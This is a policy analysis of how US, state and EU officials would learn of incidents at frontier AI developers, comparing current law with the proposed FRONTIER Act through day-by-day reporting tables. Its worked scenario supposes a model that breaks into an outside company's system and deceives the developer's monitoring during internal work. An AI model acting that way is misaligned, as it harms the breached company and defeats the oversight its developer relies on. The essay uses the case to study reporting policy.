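The best argument for routine access is that officials who need grounds for suspicion usually get them from a victim, a journalist or the company, and in several of the 2026 incidents none of those three knew for weeks or months. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* quotes Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for all frontier developers. Purser says oversight gets harder as models improve, because people find it "harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing". The National Law Review reports that some Democrats would go as far as a federal charter for AI companies, like a bank's.

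However, routine access lets officials search a company that has done nothing wrong, and they may find something unrelated that they can use against it. It also produces a lot of material that nobody reads. Trump's view that officials can already regulate and prosecute technology companies amounts to a preference for acting after something goes wrong.

Legislators can set different rules for different kinds of records. Incident counts, risk summaries and test results are easy to send and not very intrusive, so developers can send them routinely. Once an incident is confirmed, officials could have the right to see the logs related to it. Officials should need a stronger reason, and perhaps a judge's approval, to read staff messages or take a copy of a model's weights.

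### The case against any new power

Trump said in September that existing authorities were adequate, and officials did use old laws to send many demands in 2026. If California's claim about 80 losses of control is true, those demands worked. But they followed public disclosures, and none of the old federal laws clearly required OpenAI to tell the government about an attack on someone else.

The danger of leaks depends mostly on what officials hold. A leaked incident count would embarrass a company, but a leak of the model's weights could not be undone. The Risk Evaluation Act is hard to defend as written because it lets the Energy Secretary ask for weights but does not specify how the department must protect them. Officials could get most of what they need by testing the model on the developer's own computers.

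Fears of political misuse are better founded, since the June restrictions showed how much a department could do with an unexplained letter. De Mooy argued that the secret review process rested on discretion and often on politics. The FRONTIER Act would limit the power to restrict models. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, the company could demand a hearing at which Commerce had to justify the order, and a final order would need written findings every 90 days. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. The Act would put fewer limits on the power to order extra assessments. The Under Secretary could order them "at any time" for several broad purposes, so an official with a grudge could keep one company permanently under review.

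Most of the bill would not apply to small firms. A developer would count as large only if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. The verification rules would start at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A start-up that trained a model above 10^26 operations would still have to report incidents and publish information about the model, which seems a reasonable burden for a firm that can afford such a model. The bigger weakness is that the Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them. De Mooy notes that better algorithms reduce the computing power a model needs, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the computing threshold.

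The last objection is that new duties would help China catch up. WPXI reports that Trump has resisted anything that might hinder an industry he considers critical to global competition. The objection is serious when companies would have to wait for an audit or an official's approval before release, as they might under Cantwell's framework and the Risk Evaluation Act, but it is weak against incident reports, which a few employees can write while everyone else keeps working. Senator Thune, the Republican leader, has said Congress can guard against the most serious threats without harming America's position in the race.

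### A breach under the law in force

Suppose a model at a Californian developer breaks into an outside company's system on day 0, and the developer finds out on day 7. The days in the tables count from that discovery, so "day 1" is eight days after the breach. The results depend on these assumptions:

- The developer discovers the breach on 1 December 2026, so all 30 days fall before the New York and Illinois laws take effect.
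- The developer has annual revenue above $500 million, sells the model in the EU and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. Its shares are not publicly traded.
- The model was doing ordinary internal work, and it deceived the developer's monitoring in a way that meets California's definition of a critical safety incident.
- The break-in counts as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code.
- Nobody is hurt or in imminent danger, and the model takes no personal data.
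- On the day of discovery, the developer knows all this and knows that its own model was responsible.
- It reports on the last lawful day, includes only what the law requires and makes no voluntary disclosures, even to the House Democrats who asked for reports within 48 hours.
- The victim notices nothing, no employee or journalist speaks up, and no official forwards a report or happens to be investigating the company already.

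| Official | Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 15 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Nothing | Nothing | First report, received on day 5 | No more; an update is due by day 33 |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Nothing | Nothing | The date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use | No more |
| California attorney general | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
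| New York and Illinois officials | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| CAISI, the FTC and other federal agencies | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Committee chairs, ranking members and other members of Congress | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

An office in Brussels would learn of the breach first, and a month after its discovery no federal official in Washington would know about it. The assumption about deception matters most, because nobody was hurt and without that assumption California would probably receive nothing either. If the same breach happened a few weeks later, after the New York and Illinois laws took effect, officials in both states could have a report by day 3, provided their laws covered the model.

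### The same breach under the FRONTIER Act

For the second run, suppose Congress has passed the FRONTIER Act and all its rules are in force. The developer's size and conduct, the victim's silence and the EU rules stay the same, with these further assumptions:

- The developer is in the bill's top tier and already has a licensed verifier.
- The break-in counts as a "loss of control". The bill does not define the term, but unlike California's law it does not require an injury.
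- California's attorney general has opted in, and the Under Secretary forwards reports the same day. The bill sets no deadline for this.
- The federal law overrides the state reporting duties.
- The Under Secretary alerts the verifier on day 4. On day 8 the verifier decides that its last favourable finding no longer holds, and it uses all seven days it has to report this.
- Commerce issues no emergency order.

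| Official | Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 15 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under Secretary of Commerce | Nothing | Incident report, with any details required by regulation | Verifier's report on the cause for concern and the corrections needed; supporting materials on request | The developer's response is not due until day 36 |
| California attorney general | Nothing | Incident report | Verifier's report | No more |
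| California's Office of Emergency Services | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| EU AI Office | Nothing | Nothing | First report, received on day 5 | No more; an update is due by day 33 |
| FTC and other federal agencies | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Committee chairs, ranking members and other members of Congress | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The Commerce Department and California's attorney general would be much better informed than under current law, because by day 15 each would have a report from someone with access to the company's records. Attorneys general in other states could get the same reports by opting in.

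Congress would still know nothing, but committee leaders of both parties could know by day 6 if the FRONTIER Act included the notification duty from Moran's bill, with a three-day deadline and a copy for each ranking member.

The developer took seven days to notice the breach, and no reporting deadline would have helped during that time. It might have noticed sooner if the verifier had been testing its monitoring all along, which is a reason to give the verifier routine access to the monitoring system as well as to incident reports.
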